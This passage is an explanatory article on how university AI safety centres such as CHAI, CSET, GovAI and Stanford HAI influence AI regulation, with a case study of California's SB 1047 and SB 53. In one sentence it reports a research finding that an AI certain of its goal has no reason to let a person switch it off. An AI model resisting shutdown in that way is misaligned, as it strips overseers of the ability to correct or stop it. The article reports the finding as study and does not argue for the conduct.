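# How university AI safety centres influence national and international AI regulation

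## What are academic AI safety centres, and whose rules do they try to shape?

An academic AI safety centre is a research group at, or formally tied to, a university that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm or how governments should regulate it. The early centres were at Oxford and Cambridge, and universities in North America, continental Europe and Africa have since founded more. Their members advise ministers and parliaments, help write codes and laws, take jobs in public agencies and lead scientific reviews for groups of governments. They have tried to influence rules in California, the European Union, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and at the United Nations. Because centres cannot make rules themselves, their influence depends on other people's decisions and is hard to measure and easy to overstate.

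"AI safety" has no settled meaning. The British government uses it to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of the UK Parliament, describes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and what would reduce them. Some researchers check before release that a model is reliable and behaves as instructed. Others hold that safety depends on where and how people use a system, so nobody can judge it from the model alone. A third group focuses on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The centres divide in much the same way, so a government's choice of which centre to ask for advice partly determines which of these problems it hears about.

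### Centres and their neighbours

Academic centres are most easily confused with AI safety institutes, which are state organisations that test advanced AI and advise their governments. Britain set up the first in November 2023, inside its science and technology ministry, and the United States followed within days. The British institute's main job, according to Rough, is to test new models before and after their release. Its American counterpart, called CAISSI since October 2026, works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* by NIST, the US federal agency for measurement and standards. State institutes have government backing when they ask for unreleased models, but in April 2024 many companies had still not given them early access to their most advanced systems. The EU's AI Office belongs to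 the same international network and has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Some centres combine state and university roles. Singapore's institute does the work of a state institute but is part of Nanyang Technological University, where it began in 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre. Denmark's government launched a national centre that universities run.

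A centre's name does not always show whether it is academic. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco belongs to no university. Its staff call it a research and field-building non-profit and list advocacy for safety standards among its purposes. Newcastle University's Centre for AI Safety is an academic centre, and it has no evident connection with the San Francisco organisation beyond the shared acronym CAIS. Company research teams differ from both because their members work for the firms that the rules would bind. These researchers often know the newest models better than any outsider.

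University rules can affect whether a centre remains academic, as happened with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded GovAI in 2018 as part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 he had the chance to take a senior post at the AI company DeepMind. Oxford would not allow a dual appointment, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on one, so the group left and became an independent non-profit. Only the work GovAI published before it left is therefore that of an academic centre, although many of its collaborators hold university posts.

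Its former parent, the Future of Humanity Institute, fared worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 to study very large questions about humanity's future, and its researchers helped to start both AI alignment and AI governance as fields. By the institute's own account, which is one side of a dispute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. By then, governments were recruiting in a field the institute had helped to create.

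### What kinds of centre there are

Technical centres study AI systems themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which began in August 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). One of its better-known results is that a machine meant to satisfy a person's preferences, but uncertain what they are, has a reason to let that person switch it off. The person reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine was probably about to do something they did not want. A machine that is certain of its goal lacks this reason. The result holds in a simplified mathematical game and is still far from anything that could be written into law.

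Mila, in Montreal, is a less clear example of an academic AI safety centre because its more than 1,200 researchers study machine learning as a whole, and safety is only part of that work. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the neural-network methods behind current AI, started it as a laboratory in 1993, and it became a partnership of several Montreal institutions in 2017. Its influence on AI regulation comes largely from Bengio, whom governments chose to lead an international report on the safety of advanced AI.

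Cambridge has two centres concerned with risk and ethics. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. It studies threats that could end or severely damage civilisation, including AI, engineered disease and climate change. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence grew out of it in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. The newer centre studies only intelligence, natural and artificial, but covers a wider range of questions about it, from the transparency of algorithms to the effect of AI on democracy.

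Policy centres write for officials. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington was founded in January 2019 to give policymakers analysis of new technologies and how they affect security. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) opened two months later under John Etchemendy and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (Conley, 2019, *Stanford launches new Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). HAI also does technical research and teaching, so it is only partly a policy centre. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has the most direct statement of purpose. When it began in September 2023, the Oxford Martin School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023) described its task as supporting decision-makers "to develop national and international regulation".

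The newest centres are national or regional hubs that bring together researchers from several institutions or faculties and usually promise to help public bodies, companies and scholars. Denmark's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society (CAISA), led by the universities of Copenhagen and Aalborg, was due to open on 9 May 2025 with 50 million kroner of public money for its first three years. According to the University of Copenhagen's *New national centre to strengthen responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2025), its chief researchers think it could become an AI version of Denmark's health security agency, though it has no regulatory powers. Newcastle University approved its centre in July 2025 and officially launched it that autumn (Newcastle University, 2025). Its researchers concentrate on systems where failure is dangerous, such as those in hospitals, vehicles and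 power supply. Newcastle University's *The Centre for AI Safety* lists contributing to national and international policymaking among the centre's planned work. The University of Cape Town hosts a hub with an African remit.

### From declaration to statute

The rules these centres hope to influence differ greatly in legal force. A rule here means any text meant to govern the people who develop or use AI. The table lists the kinds of rules from weakest to strongest.

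| Kind of rule | Who adopts it | Cost of ignoring it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments, usually at a summit | Embarrassment | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| Guideline | A ministry, an agency or an international organisation | No legal penalty | OECD AI Principles, 2019 |
| Standard | A standards body, whose committees include industry experts | None directly, though customers may insist on it | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, 2023 |
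| Code of practice | A public authority approves it and companies choose whether to sign | Loss of a recognised way to show compliance, where a law stands behind the code | EU code for general-purpose AI, 2025 |
| Statute | A legislature | Fines or court orders | EU AI Act, 2024 |

Lawyers call declarations, guidelines and voluntary codes "soft law" because no legal penalty attaches directly to them. The table is ordered by legal force, but practical effect can differ, and a statute may do little until somebody uses it. A technical standard is not binding when a committee publishes it, yet under the EU's AI Act a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. Similarly, a developer that signs and follows the EU code, which academics helped to write, has an accepted way to demonstrate compliance. Small changes of wording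 in a voluntary text can therefore matter a good deal to a company.

Britain illustrates that last point. In 2024, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Rough notes that the government had introduced no such law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave it a power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but it had not yet used that power. Meanwhile, it relied on summits and on testing by its institute. American federal policy also relies on voluntary instruments, and NIST tasks CAISI with developing guidelines and helping industry write voluntary standards. A centre in Oxford or Washington that wants to shape its own national government's rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) has therefore mostly had soft law to work on, while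 the EU and some American states have offered statutes.

### From 2012 to 2026

The first Cambridge centre opened in 2012, but no government had a body devoted to the safety of advanced AI until 2023. The early centres spoke mainly to other researchers. In 2015 the Cambridge centre helped to organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter, whose signatories asked for research on making AI safe and beneficial, not for a law. The centre also reached some politicians by helping to found a cross-party group on future generations in the British Parliament, a forum for interested members with no power over legislation. In 2018 researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, with partners in companies and think tanks, published a report on malicious uses of AI. Its first recommendation was that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, which few were yet doing.

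In 2019 academic AI centres grew closer to policymakers, at least in the United States. CSET opened in Washington under Jason Matheny, who had directed the American intelligence agencies' advanced research programme and so had worked among the centre's intended readers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, spoke at the symposium that launched Stanford HAI, as HIT Consultant (2019) reported. His speech committed him to nothing, but it does show that a senior politician now thought the subject worth an appearance.

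The larger change came in 2023, after the public success of chatbots and warnings from prominent scientists. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and in November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Participating governments backed a scientific report chaired by Bengio. Formal appointments then became more common. In 2024 the European Commission named academics among the chairs drafting its code of practice, and Newsom asked Li and other scholars for advice on frontier models. In 2025 the Danish government launched its own academic centre. In 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI that included university researchers.

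The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) lists affiliates of its AI initiative who held senior roles at the EU AI Office and the British institute by January 2026. The school describes this as "translating research into regulation", but this is its own publicity, and the appointments don't establish whether these affiliates have changed any rules.

In 2025, the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and observers took the change as a sign that it would not address matters such as algorithmic bias. The American institute changed its name in June. In July, Newcastle approved a new centre with "safety" in its title.

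### What counts as crossing a border

Academic centres can exert influence across borders in more than one way, most obviously by advising foreign governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has presented evidence to British MPs at home, and abroad it has held a meeting in New Delhi with senior government and scientific figures ahead of India's 2026 AI summit. Its affiliates at the EU AI Office are another cross-border example, since Britain is outside the EU. Danish researchers hope that CAISA will help to shape AI policy in Europe as well as in Denmark.

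Legislators also borrow definitions and numerical thresholds from laws elsewhere, and an academic whose argument helped to produce the original may never have spoken to the people who copied it. This kind of influence can be far-reaching, but it is difficult to trace because the legislators who borrow a rule have usually read the original law and not the research behind it.

A third way for academic centres to influence rules is through international bodies. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford initiative, belongs to an expert group on AI futures at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, according to its profile of him. Such bodies rarely bind their members, but they can agree on terms and evidence that national officials later use. The UN panel may come to do the same for a much larger group of countries.

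Research can also provoke a foreign government it was not meant to advise. In May 2023 Chinese officials said they would restrict foreign access to some public information, citing studies in which think tanks such as CSET had used Chinese sources to examine links between the military and private companies. Some governments also work against the spread of rules. NIST says CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An academic who advises the EU or South Africa on regulating American models may therefore face opposition from a US government body.

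## By what routes does research reach a rule, and how can influence be shown?

Research from an academic centre can reach rule-makers in several ways. Officials may commission a report from the centre's researchers, ask them to draft a text, appoint them to a standing panel or hire them. Researchers can also give evidence to a parliamentary committee or answer a public consultation. Officials sometimes borrow a concept from the academic literature. Each route gives officials something different, and some leave far better evidence than others of whether the research mattered.

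### Six routes to a rule

For a commissioned report, an official poses a question and chooses the authors, who write an analysis, usually with recommendations. California's governor requested such a report on frontier models in 2024. The official can shelve the report, and legislators can ignore it even if the official likes it. This route leaves a dated request, a published report and sometimes a later bill to compare with the report. The evidence is weakest at the commissioning stage, because an official who already knows which answer would be welcome can choose authors likely to give it.

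Researchers with a drafting role write the wording of a rule. The authority that appointed them still has to approve it, and companies and governments can press for changes before it does. If the authority publishes successive drafts, as happened with the EU's code for general-purpose AI, readers can see in which draft a clause was added or removed, but they cannot tell from the drafts alone who asked for the change.

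A standing panel gives officials a summary of the evidence and a set of terms for discussing the subject. The governments that back the panel choose its members and decide what it may examine, and each can disregard the result. Panel reports are usually public, but they draw on so many authors and studies that one centre's contribution is hard to separate from the rest.

A researcher who moves into government brings technical judgement and useful contacts. Superiors can still overrule the researcher, and conflict-of-interest rules may prevent them from working on certain decisions. Outsiders can see the appointment but little of its effect, because an internal memo that changed a minister's mind may not reach an archive for decades.

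Testimony and consultation replies give officials an argument about a particular proposal. The civil servants who summarise the replies can leave it out, and ministers need not follow it. A dated document with the centre's name on it is excellent evidence that the centre took part, but doesn't show that it had any influence. Relevant research is rarely lacking. Wincott, Jaso Tamame and colleagues (2026), in *Overton Engage*, built a database of public invitations to academics and compared 5,059 British ones with the recent publications of 161 universities and colleges. For 97.3% of the invitations, their software found at least one paper that closely matched the subject. Citing earlier research, they note that informal networks, earlier relationships and uneven information often decide who takes part. Their database also covers only published invitations, so it misses private ones, such as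 those made by telephone.

Borrowing a concept, such as a definition or a cut-off from a paper or a foreign law, requires the least contact between researchers and rule-makers. Government lawyers or legislators can still remove the concept, and a shared phrase or number may be the only evidence of the borrowing. The best-known case in AI regulation is the compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply to a model.

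### Why officials listen, and when

The standard theory of expert influence across borders comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on knowledge and power, starts from uncertainty. A government that faces damage to the ozone layer cannot work out its own interest by guessing what other governments intend. It needs someone to explain how the damage happens and what a given measure would do about it. Haas calls the networks of professionals who can supply such explanations epistemic communities. Their members may come from different disciplines, and need not be natural scientists, but they share four things:

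- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- criteria for deciding what counts as valid knowledge;
- a common policy project.

Influence then builds in stages. Uncertain officials ask for advice, and the experts' explanation shapes how those officials see their country's interest. Members of the community gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the original request. Officials they have persuaded may then persuade other governments, so that policies in several countries converge.

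Haas wrote that how far governments follow such networks still depends heavily on the distribution of power between states. In the same issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who helped to plan the economic order after the Second World War. Haas concluded from that study that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict. Frontier AI is hardly such an area now that a US agency has the task of protecting American technology from foreign regulation.

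Two decades later Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had not developed much. Most researchers had narrowed it to groups of scientists and had examined single cases, which cannot show how often experts fail. According to Cross, such a community is more likely to persuade when the issue is both uncertain and prominent, and when the experts have access to decision-makers, arrive early or at a technical stage, and look more credible and united than their rivals. It also helps if the field has respected numerical data and if the experts' goals suit the institutions they address. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies these conditions to AI researchers. It credits them with access to senior people in companies and politics. On military AI it reports doubts that they were as coherent a group as the experts who had promoted limits on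 anti-ballistic missiles during the Cold War.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), another classic, deals with timing. It draws on interviews with people who dealt with health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three streams that run largely separately: problems that attract attention, proposals that specialists have been refining for years, and political events such as elections. Occasionally the streams meet and a "policy window" opens for a short time. People with a finished proposal can then push it through, while those who only start writing at that point are usually too late. The public success of chatbots opened a window of this kind in 2023. Policy windows also make influence harder to prove, because many people are demanding action at once. If a rule follows a centre's paper by six months, that wider demand may have produced it without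 any influence from the paper.

Officials can use research in ways its authors would not recognise as influence. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven meanings of "using" research. One is tactical use, in which an official puts off a decision because a study is under way. Later writers often use three categories, which *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (Mokarrama and Alhoori, 2025) takes from Vilkins and Grant. Instrumental use is direct, as when an official sets a reporting deadline because a study supports it. Conceptual use is slower, with research changing how officials see a problem and, over the years, what they decide. Symbolic use is selective, as when a minister quotes a study to defend a choice already made.

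Weiss argued in 1977 that officials use research mainly to understand a problem, and less often to find a solution. Conaway concludes in *Carrie Conaway recommends "Research for policy's sake"* that conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. If so, citations give a skewed picture of influence, because a minister who uses a study symbolically has good reason to cite it, while an official whose view of a subject has changed may not remember which paper began the change.

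### The AI safety community

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping groups have merged into a distinct AI safety epistemic community. Their common ground includes effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions) and the study of threats to humanity's survival. They examine four places where the community recruits members and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They open with the example of a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models. They conclude that the community will continue to have a say in public discussion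 of AI because such members now work across companies, universities and policy organisations.

That fits Haas's claim that jobs inside institutions make influence last. It also makes the influence of any one university centre harder to establish. Forums, prizes and career advice come mostly from outside universities. An official may hear the same idea from a think-tank analyst, a company researcher and an Oxford academic who all read the same posts, and would probably have heard it without the academic.

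It is less clear whether the community meets Haas's condition of shared criteria for valid knowledge. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten papers on alignment, the technical problem of keeping an AI system's goals compatible with human values. None reported an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but even at the upper end of the statistical margin, only about 28% of such papers would report one. Officials who rely on these papers are mostly relying on claims with no reported independent check.

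Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, report a discussion at a British workshop among five senior university researchers, four staff of regulatory bodies and four people from think tanks, civil society and business. The participants credited the AI safety community with the spread of state AI safety institutes and recurring summits. They thought public excitement about existential risk may have helped, but that the community succeeded mainly because its approach suited policymakers. Safety researchers brought numbers, such as scores from tests of dangerous capabilities. They proposed concrete measures, such as requiring developers to have people attack a model to find its weaknesses before release. They also suggested additions to existing rules rather than a whole new system.

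This explanation is plausible and agrees with Cross's condition about numerical data, but it is the impression of a small group that had met to discuss a different subject, how people behave with AI systems, and that mostly worked on AI safety or on critical theory about AI. Institutes and summits are also not binding rules. By contrast, a practitioner's post, *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, argues that decision-makers do not read much AI safety policy work because it combines a review of technical capabilities with high-level suggestions and avoids the hardest problems of implementation. Both accounts may be right about different people. An agency can easily adopt a test that yields a score, but after reading a general essay on governance it still has to work out budgets and legal powers for itself.

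### Four tests of influence

Claims of influence usually rest on access, such as a centre's director having met the minister or sat on the committee. Most routes to influence require access, but ministers meet many people whose advice they ignore. Research can also influence a rule without access, when officials borrow a concept from it.

Timing is a stricter test. The recommendation has to come before the clause, and the evidence is stronger if earlier drafts lacked the clause. Matching text is stricter still, provided the match is distinctive. Calls for "transparency" are common in writing about AI, so finding the word in a statute doesn't show influence. A shared mistake, or an unusual number or definition that appears in both texts, is much harder to explain by chance.

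The hardest part of showing influence is establishing what would have happened without it. Other groups may have recommended the same clause, or the officials may have thought of it themselves. To address this problem, the studies in Haas's journal issue compared policymakers in one country before and after the experts became active, and countries with active experts to countries without them. Both comparisons are difficult for AI because few governments have adopted binding rules for frontier models. Those governments can also read each other's laws, so a country without active experts of its own may still have taken the experts' ideas from another country's law.

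### A worked example

Process tracing combines such tests in a single case. The investigator lists the steps by which the research would have had to reach the rule, then looks for the evidence that each step should have left. Evidence supports a claim of influence only to the extent that it would have been less likely without influence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can express this numerically.

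Suppose an investigator begins with a 30% probability that a centre influenced a law. The law contains a clause that repeats the centre's recommendation and was missing from earlier drafts. The investigator judges that such a clause would appear with probability 0.6 if the centre had influence and 0.1 if it had none. The probability that the centre had influence and the clause appeared is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the probability that it had no influence and the clause still appeared is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The estimated probability of influence therefore rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 72%.

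Suppose the investigator knows only that the centre sent a comment on the bill. Active centres send comments whether or not they have influence, so the probability of a comment might be 0.9 with influence and 0.7 without. The same calculation gives 0.27 out of 0.76, or just over 35%, so the comment hardly changes the estimate.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability if there was influence | Probability if there was none | Estimate, starting from 30% |
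|---|---|---|---|
| A new clause repeats the recommendation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 72% |
| The same clause, but several other groups had also asked for it | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% |
| The centre sent a comment | 0.9 | 0.7 | just over 35% |
| The centre sent no comment | 0.1 | 0.3 | 12.5% |

In the second row, the law and the centre's report are the same as before, and only the behaviour of other groups has changed, yet the estimate falls from 72% to 39%. An investigator who reads only the centre's submission cannot tell the two situations apart. The last two rows show that missing evidence can matter more than evidence that is found. Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a requirement that certain evidence be present if a claim is true. Failing the test seriously weakens the claim, while passing it adds little support. The distinctive clause is closer to a "smoking gun", meaning evidence that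 would be surprising if the claim were false.

The calculation is only as reliable as the probabilities investigators choose, often when they already know the outcome. They can also count one fact several times, for example by treating the matching clause and its late appearance as separate discoveries when the 0.6 and the 0.1 already cover both. The method is useful because a sceptic and an enthusiast have to say which number they disagree about, which is usually the probability of seeing the same evidence without any influence.

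### Counting policy citations

Counting policy citations, meaning references to research in government, think-tank or international documents, may be a quicker way to measure influence. Most recent studies of these citations use Overton, a commercial index of policy documents. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited only 3.9% of them at least once by June 2020. The share was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities but 0.9% in mathematics and computer science. It was about 0.4% for conference papers, the form in which computer scientists publish much of their work. A legal scholar at an AI centre will therefore tend to look far more influential on this measure than a colleague who designs safety tests, regardless of how officials regard their work.

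Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, found that 7.7% of 17.5 million policy documents cited scholarly work. The share was 4.7% for government documents and 31.0% for think tank documents. Documents about law cited research least. A centre can therefore collect many policy citations from think tanks that have no power to make rules. An official may also consult a study without citing it, as Murat and colleagues point out. Overton covers Africa, Asia and Latin America thinly, so a low count for a South African centre is hard to interpret.

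*Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) is the most direct check on whether citations track influence. It compares policy citations with the outcomes that British researchers with public grants must report, which include any influence on policy. Across 67,702 projects, the number of reported influences and the number of policy citations had a correlation of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Either number therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.66 for projects under the research council for engineering and physical sciences, and 0.22 for those under the one for the natural environment. When Szomszor and Adie counted only reported influences that were themselves citations, the overall correlation fell to 0.32, although one would expect a closer match. The reported influences are also an uncertain measure,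 because they are researchers' own claims. The operator of the Overton database paid for the study and employs Adie, though results this uneven do little to promote the database.

Policy citations also take years to accumulate, which is a problem for AI because governments wrote most of their rules for frontier models between 2023 and 2026. In Fang and colleagues' sample, policy documents had cited 6.5% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019. In addition, Overton matches references through the permanent identifiers that journals give their articles, and a report on a centre's own website often has none.

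Even a citation that Overton finds may reflect little more than fame. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta-González, 2025) analysed nearly 150,000 articles and found that citations by other scholars were the strongest predictor of citations in policy. It also describes a study of 86 New South Wales policy documents on childhood obesity, in which the researchers decided that a mention was not enough to demonstrate an effect on policymaking. Mokarrama and Alhoori summarise another Australian case, in which every reference in a set of injury compensation policies served to support the policy, the pattern that symbolic use would produce. Citation counts can suggest where to look for influence, but confirming it still requires reading the documents.

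### What universities say about themselves

Universities publish their own accounts of influence, and in Britain they have a financial reason to do so. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise that grades university research, helps determine public funding. Effects outside academia made up 25% of the assessment in 2021, according to Dorta-González. Departments submit impact case studies to demonstrate these effects. The 2014 exercise produced 6,637 public case studies, each four pages long, with up to six references to the underlying research. About a fifth concerned informing government policy.

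The format favours success at every step. A department chooses which cases to submit and leaves out reports that ministers never read. Its own staff or professional writers write the account, and the assessors reward large effects. Officials asked for a supporting letter have little reason to refuse, and two universities can each claim credit for the same clause of a law. Even if everyone is honest, the finished collection doesn't show how many recommendations failed, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from it.

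A high grade from the assessors does not show that research affected a rule either. Szomszor and Adie compared the grades with policy citations to the research behind the case studies, using whole departments because the scores of individual cases are secret. The correlation reached 0.52 in economics and was at most 0.30 in computer science, and they found no statistically reliable relation in law and politics. A weak relation is unsurprising because many case studies have nothing to do with policy.

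In the terms of the worked example, a university that had some contact with officials is almost as likely to claim influence when it had no influence as when it had some, so the claim alone should barely change the estimate. The details can be much stronger evidence, because a good case study names the official, the document and the date, and an outsider can check these against drafts and other groups' submissions. A full list of a centre's recommendations, including those that officials rejected, would be better evidence still, but the REF does not require one.

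## What happens when a government commissions academics before it legislates?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a senator's bill to regulate frontier AI and asked a group of mostly academic experts how the state should approach the subject. A year later he signed a lighter bill by the same senator, who had expanded it after the experts reported. Legislative staff analysed the second bill before the report came out, a month afterwards and again just before the final votes, so readers can check claims about the experts' influence against successive versions of the text.

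### The veto and the commission

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the vetoed bill, SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen these rules. A developer whose model caused death or serious damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

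In his veto message Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He also wanted a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked three people to help provide that analysis: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford HAI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

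The three leaders recruited mostly academics. The final report credits 23 people, including the leaders, and 19 of them worked at Stanford or Berkeley. The contributors took part as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions, and some also worked on the EU's code of practice. In December 2024, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models promised a draft in early 2025, a round of comments and a final report by the summer (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024).

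The group released the draft on schedule, on 18 March 2025, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) invited academics and other interested people to comment. CalMatters, a Californian news outlet, reported that a trade association of technology companies praised the group's care over existing laws, while Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chairs an advocacy group on technology and democracy, complained that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see. Wiener said his office was considering which recommendations to put into his new bill, SB 53.

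The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out on 17 June. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) counted more than 60 submissions on the draft, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. In response to these comments and to new research, they added evidence that models might help novices make biological weapons. They also wrote more about AI that companies use internally before releasing it, and strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on computing power. They did not say who made which comment, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company or a critic prompted a given change.

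### "Trust but verify"

Bommasani and colleagues start from a dilemma set out in the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chaired. Governments that act early may choose measures that prove useless, but if they wait for proof they may act too late. The Californian group proposes beginning with rules that produce evidence. Because developers know most about their own models, the group argues, the state should make them publish more of what they know and give outsiders the means to check it.

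The group supports this with the history of tobacco and oil companies. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful but stressed uncertainty in public. Oil companies' scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately, and the companies then publicly played down the danger. The group argues that independent assessment could have given policymakers that evidence sooner. Some commenters replied that AI companies already publish safety reports and cooperate more than tobacco or oil firms did. The group kept the comparison but wrote that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. It also cited a 2024 index, which two of its members had helped compile, that gave leading developers an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

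The main recommendations cover five subjects:

- On transparency, developers should disclose more about how they obtain training data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release. The public should also learn more about how people use the models afterwards.
- On third-party evaluation, independent researchers need legal protection, because companies' terms of service often let them ban or sue people who test models for flaws.
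- On whistleblowers, lawmakers could protect people who report dangerous conduct even if it breaks no law. The authors leave open whether to include contractors, which would improve accountability but cost companies more.
- On incidents, developers should have to report serious harms to the government, and users should be able to. The list of reportable events should start narrow and grow with experience.
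- On thresholds, lawmakers should choose a measure that suits the purpose of the rule and provide a way to replace it. They should not rely on computing power alone and should be wary of measures based on the size of a company.

The report did not argue for or against any bill, and it often said only that lawmakers "may consider" an option. It did not propose a ban on releasing dangerous models or a duty to be able to shut them down. A legislator could write several quite different laws and plausibly claim that each followed the report.

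### The bill before and after the report

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 and amended it in February and March, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the version of 27 March, which came nine days after the group's draft. Its two main parts were protection for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Both had been in SB 1047, but MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that some safety advocates were disappointed that Wiener had left out that bill's reporting and auditing duties.

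Wiener had dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on dangerous releases and the new state board before the group published anything, and the veto is enough to explain why. The academics therefore did not persuade the legislature to replace a strict law with a mild one.

On 9 July, three weeks after the group finished its final report, Wiener announced an expansion of the bill that would require developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). Encode AI (2025), a youth-led advocacy organisation that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments would codify the group's recommendations.

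Some details of the July text are much better evidence for that claim than the general subject of transparency. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how much access outside testers had to a model before its release, whether they were independent and whether the developer limited what they could disclose. The July bill required developers to publish all of this. The group had also listed three tests for a threshold: how early a company can tell that the rule covers it, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. The bill required the state's attorney general to weigh the same three points when updating the definition of a large developer. Wiener's staff are unlikely to have arrived at both lists without the report or its authors' earlier work.

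The new incident system also followed the report's design, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public. The report cites two papers from CSET, the Georgetown centre, for this combination. The idea appears to have passed from one academic centre to a group led largely by people at two other universities, and then into a bill.

The Assembly committee then pushed the bill closer to the report. Its staff noted in July that Wiener had not yet included independent audits, which they called a key element of the group's advice. He agreed to require annual audits of developers from 2030, by which time more auditors might exist. This only partly matched the group's advice, because the auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own safety plan, whereas the group mainly wanted independent researchers to be free to test the models.

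Another July amendment limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million. The staff presented it as an answer to the group's criticism of relying on computing power alone, though the group had also warned against thresholds based on company size. The staff linked the figure to a proposal that the AI company Anthropic had published on 7 July.

### What the September amendments removed

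In early September Wiener narrowed the bill again. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in another analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), for a second hearing on 11 September. The table compares the group's recommendations with the vetoed bill and with SB 53 before and after the report.

| Recommendation | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 in March 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
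|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and test results | Yes, with redactions | No | Yes for large developers, and basic facts from smaller ones |
| Independent evaluation | Outside audits | No | No audits; large developers state how far outsiders took part |
| Whistleblower protection | Broad | Broad | Only for employees who handle safety risks |
| Incident reporting | Yes | No | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for the public |
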